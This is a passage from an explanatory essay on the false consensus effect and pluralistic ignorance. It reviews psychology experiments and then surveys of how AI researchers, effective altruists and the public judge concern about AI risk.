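The students' estimates in the third experiment are harder to defend. Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students, who estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. The students then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20, and revised their estimates each time. Students who would have worn the sign themselves began about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. After imagining 20 people who had agreed, the two groups were still 14.9 points apart, with average estimates of 66.7% and 51.8%.

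With a uniform prior, a student who would agree has seen 21 out of 21 people agree, counting their own choice, and should estimate an agreement rate of 22/23, or 95.7%. A student who would refuse has seen 20 out of 21 agree and should estimate 21/23, or 91.3%. The two estimates should differ by 1/23, about 4 points, and even with the vaguest Beta prior they would differ by less than 5.

The students' estimates were also far too low. Even after hearing of 20 participants in a row who had agreed, those who would have refused thought that only about half of the participants had. Perhaps they didn't believe such a sample or didn't think it was random. But people generally make little use of samples. Another 97 students did the same exercise with chips from an urn, and three quarters of them left their estimate at 50% after drawing one blue chip. After 20 blue chips, the average estimate was about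 84%, when it should have been 95%. So the gap in the sandwich-board task persisted partly because students learned too little from other people, not only because they trusted themselves too much.

All of this assumes that people's choices shape their estimates, but people may also agree to something because they think most others would. Of the students who heard about the 20 volunteers before making their own choice, 43% said they would wear the sign, compared with 31% of those who chose first. Krueger and Clement took the lack of a significant difference as tentative evidence against conformity, but the difference only narrowly misses significance and is in the direction conformity would produce.

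Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, paid people for accurate estimates of others' choices. Each session had 16 participants, who made simple decisions such as whether to take their payment now or a month later with 10% interest. In half of the rounds, they saw what four randomly selected participants had chosen before predicting what the other 11 had chosen. In those rounds, they gave their own choice less weight than the choices of the others, which is the opposite of a truly false consensus effect. In the other rounds, their estimates leaned towards their own choices, but without information about others, it was impossible to tell whether they leaned too far.

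A second experiment in Engelmann and Strobel's *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of an Anomaly* (2004) made the same kind of information harder to notice. Students in groups of four each decided whether to hold a lottery, which cost every member of the group €2 and paid €10 to one of them. They then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other groups had chosen a lottery, and earned €15 for an exact answer. Some students learned how many lotteries their own group had chosen. Others learned only their own payoff, from which they could work out the number. For example, a student who had chosen a lottery and now had €16 could infer that there had been two lotteries, so one other member had chosen one.

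Everyone in a group had the same information, so their estimates should have been the same on average. Among students who were told the number directly, the effect reversed in seven of the nine groups whose members had made different choices (another was tied after the researchers excluded a student who had taken part before). This is what you would expect if people ignored their own choice. When three of the four members had chosen a lottery, each of those three saw two others choose one, but the fourth member saw three and so gave a higher estimate. Among students who saw only their payoff, the usual effect appeared in all ten such groups.

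Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people use information about others when it is handed to them directly, and otherwise judge others by themselves. The students who saw only their payoff also spent less time on their estimates, which suggests that most of them never tried to work out what the others had chosen.

That explains the difference between the two groups of students, but it doesn't fully explain the 1994 results, since Krueger and Clement also stated other people's choices plainly. But their information was hypothetical or supposedly came from a database, and they didn't reward accuracy. Engelmann and Strobel's participants learned what people in the same session had just done, and earned money for accuracy. Payment alone didn't remove the effect in a third version of the lottery experiment, where students made a paid guess about their own group before learning anything about it.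 Those who had chosen a lottery gave higher estimates than those who hadn't in all six mixed groups. Once they learned the real number, the effect reversed in five of the six. The most likely explanation is that people set their own choice aside when they have believable, easily noticed information about the group and some reason to use it. But neither pair of researchers varied payment and believability separately.

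Ignoring your own choice doesn't always improve your estimate, either. Exact answers were slightly more common among students who saw only their payoff (10 of 48) than among those who knew their group's choices (6 of 48). Engelmann and Strobel suspect that the better-informed students relied too heavily on a sample of three.

### Whether people reason this way

Estimates can be close to the Bayesian answer even if nobody reaches them by weighing evidence. *Beliefs about Others* (Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff, 2020) tested the reasoning without involving attitudes. Participants drew a ball from an urn that held either two dark balls and one light one or the reverse. After they put it back, another participant drew from the same urn, and the first had to guess the colour of the second ball. If the two kinds of urn are equally likely, the chance of a match is 5/9, as in Dawes's example, but about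 70% of participants put the chance at 50%.

Over the whole experiment, between 50% and 70% of participants ignored their own ball completely, and few relied on it too much. Many reasoned that nothing had changed once the ball was back in the urn. Demonstrating the procedure with real urns and balls made little difference.

So people who readily treat their own tastes as typical often fail to draw the same inference from a ball they have just been given. This makes it unlikely that everyday projection is a deliberate statistical inference. A later study by Krueger, described in a Brown University news release (2000), also suggests this. Students who saw themselves as neat or witty tended to think their social group was too, but when asked whether they were typical college students, most said no.

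## How well AI researchers and AI safety supporters judge the spread of concern about AI

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether they worry about AI and what share of their colleagues do. The average guess can reveal pluralistic ignorance if it differs from the actual share, but detecting a false consensus effect requires comparing the worried researchers' guesses with everyone else's.

A metabelief survey asks people to give their own view and to predict the group's answers. Two projects have run such surveys among people who work on AI or care about its risks.

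### Language researchers in 2022

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language technology. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. The analysis covers 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. They said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and guessed what share of such researchers would agree. Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, though the survey deliberately left the term undefined.

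| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent developments are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
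| Scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |

The researchers' average estimates of how many people agreed that AGI matters and that AI could cause a catastrophe were very close to the true figures. This match is less impressive than it looks, because respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and the survey team averaged the midpoints. If everyone had picked the correct range, the average would have been 50% for the AGI statement and 30% for the catastrophe statement. The averages came closer to the true figures only because some respondents picked ranges that were too high.

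Individual guesses were much worse than the averages. In a longer preprint, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) compared respondents by how confident they were in their predictions. Those who called themselves completely confident were off by 20.9 points on average across the survey. The most accurate group, who were only slightly confident, were off by 18.5. (The width of the ranges accounts for a few points of this.)

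Errors of that size are compatible with a large false consensus effect. If the 58% who considered AGI a priority had guessed 65%, and the others had guessed 44%, the overall average would still have been 56%, with an estimate gap of 21 points. The researchers did relate people's opinions to one another, finding for example that 74% of those who considered AGI a priority saw recent developments as steps towards it, compared with 37% of those who didn't. But they report the predictions only for respondents as a whole, and nobody seems to have published them split by respondents' own answers.

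The survey's largest shared error, 30 points, was on the statement about scaling. Michael and colleagues suggest that enthusiasts for scaling were too prominent in public discussion. They also point out that people who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, which would raise predictions of support for any unpopular view.

The sample may also have contributed to the error. Respondents predicted the views of all active NLP researchers, but only about 5% of them took part. Academics made up 73% of the sample, and respondents may have expected more answers from industry, where scaling has more support. But the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to explain a 30-point error.

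### Effective altruists and alignment researchers in 2024

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and, separately, about 125 alignment researchers. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, people rated statements or causes on a five-point scale and then predicted how their community would rate them.

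Effective altruists expected their community to give AI risk and existential risk an average rating of 4.43 as causes, but the actual average was 3.84. Most considered AI risk "somewhat promising" and thought others would consider it "very promising". They also overestimated support for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. About a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but their predictions implied that more than 40% would.

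AE Studio describes such results as a false consensus effect, but the averages fit pluralistic ignorance better, because people typically thought the community rated AI risk higher than they themselves did. The people who rated AI risk highest may also have predicted the highest community ratings, which would be false consensus, but the averages can't show whether they did.

Part of the 0.59-point error may come from the choice of participants. AE Studio surveyed effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, but asked them to predict the views of the whole community, including alignment researchers, who presumably rate AI risk highly. AE Studio says that its main results hold up under other rules about whom to include, and that the predictions match how the movement's large funders allocate their money. Participants may have inferred the community's views from that funding.

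The alignment researchers were good at predicting which kinds of research their colleagues found promising. They were worse at predicting how alarmed those colleagues were. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful other researchers were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives. In both cases they imagined a gloomier field than the one that answered the survey. (These are views from 2024, and they may have changed a good deal since.)

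Some readers doubted that the sample represented the field. One reader quit the survey because it was long, and suspected that the people who finished it were more junior than the label "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year.

AE Studio's write-up does not report the correlation between each person's own rating and their prediction, but anyone could calculate it from the anonymised answers AE Studio published. Even the smaller sample would give a better than 90% chance of detecting a correlation of .31, the average in the 1985 meta-analysis. There also seems to be no newer survey of what AI researchers think their colleagues believe, so that evidence is at least two years old.

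### How worried the experts are

To tell whether someone overestimates experts' concern about AI, we need to know how concerned experts are, and the answer depends heavily on the question they are asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or higher.

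In June and July 2024, a team at University College London used an open question to ask more than 4,000 researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Of the 3,718 who wrote something, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy.

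The two results could both be true of the same people. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. No worry was common by this measure, and even the top one, malicious use, got only 10.6%. The impact on jobs got 7.1%, but many of the other 93% of researchers may still worry about unemployment.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control was a separate category, with 4.0%, and there were smaller ones for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together the five categories come to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into up to three of them. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", but also acknowledges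 that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

| Question | Survey | Answers that express concern |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment? | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | At least half said 5% or more |
| Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century? | Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 36% agreed |
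| Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 9% said they do |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |

The surveys reached different researchers in different years, so wording can't explain all of the variation. But two of the figures come from the same survey, and all of the figures are consistent with one another.

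Critics say the AI Impacts survey pushes people towards alarming answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. He declined to take part after reading the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Others point to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

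AI Impacts' *FAQ* mainly addresses the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the researchers contacted answered at least one question, and 95% of those finished the survey, so few could have quit because of the questions on extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%.

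This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the 5% figure. But if people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same number as everyone else, the number may partly reflect how the question was worded. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which people's estimates of extinction risk fell almost a millionfold when the prompt gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that the result would hold up widely, but agrees that experts' predictions often change with the wording. It also concedes that many respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction.

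AI Impacts has also criticized the London survey, including for its response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the 4% counts only the responses the London team kept for analysis, while the 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. About 7.6% of the people the London team emailed started its survey, which is still only about half the AI Impacts rate. The London team also did nothing comparable to AI Impacts to check whether its respondents were typical.

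Someone who fears extinction can therefore say that half of AI researchers see at least a 1 in 20 chance of extinction or a similar outcome, while someone who thinks the fear is overblown can say that nearly 97% of researchers didn't mention it when asked for their biggest worry. Both figures are real, so each person can go on believing that most experts agree with them. They are much like the two students who pictured different situations when asked to wear the "Repent" sign.

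Researchers' impressions of how widely concern is shared may also depend on which colleagues they talk to. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of the researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. A researcher whose colleagues all expect AGI will hear about extinction more often than one whose colleagues don't, and may form a different idea of what the field thinks. But neither survey asked researchers to guess their colleagues' answers, so neither can show whether this happens.

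### How worried the public is

Americans express broad concern about AI when pollsters ask about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The comparison includes a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

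People may tell a pollster that they are concerned about AI and still care more about other things. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The paper also reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best.

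The paper comes from campaign and policy organisations that want to mobilise people, and it tested how well messages do that, not whether people believe them. The results also predate the 2026 polls, and AI may have become more important to the public since then. But they are compatible with the Quinnipiac figure. An AI safety supporter would be right to guess that most Americans have some concern about AI and human survival, but probably wrong to expect warnings of extinction to move most people to act.

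Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that many supporters do expect this. In a footnote to fellow members of the AI safety community, they write, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and add that this makes it hard to see how most people could react differently. That would be a clear case of projection, but they are giving their impression of their own community and did not measure what its members expect.

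If supporters do judge public concern by their colleagues' concern, the reasoning is unsound, because they are not a representative sample of the public. People join the AI safety community largely because the arguments about AI risk worried them, so a hundred worried colleagues are little better evidence about the country than one. The community is unusual in other ways too. In AE Studio's sample of about 125 alignment researchers, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, most people were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative.

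AI researchers in general are also a poor guide to public opinion, but they would mislead in the opposite direction. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. They found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. A researcher who assumed that the public shared colleagues' views would greatly underestimate public concern about AI.

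People outside these communities also misjudge one another. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less willing to adopt it themselves. This is another case of pluralistic ignorance, but it provides little evidence about views on existential risk, since someone can enjoy using AI and still fear its future effects.

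No study seems to have asked AI safety supporters how worried they think the public is and compared their answers with polls. It is therefore uncertain whether supporters misjudge public opinion, but they will tend to overestimate how many people share their level of concern if they generalise from themselves and their friends without allowing for how unusual they are.

AI safety supporters may well allow for their own concern when they estimate how many others share it, and may even overcorrect. The alignment researchers misjudged their own colleagues, but supporters who see themselves as a small minority could easily underestimate concern among the public. Because 73% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned about human survival, a guess can be at most 27 points too high but up to 73 points too low. A proper test would ask supporters and non-supporters to predict the same poll result.
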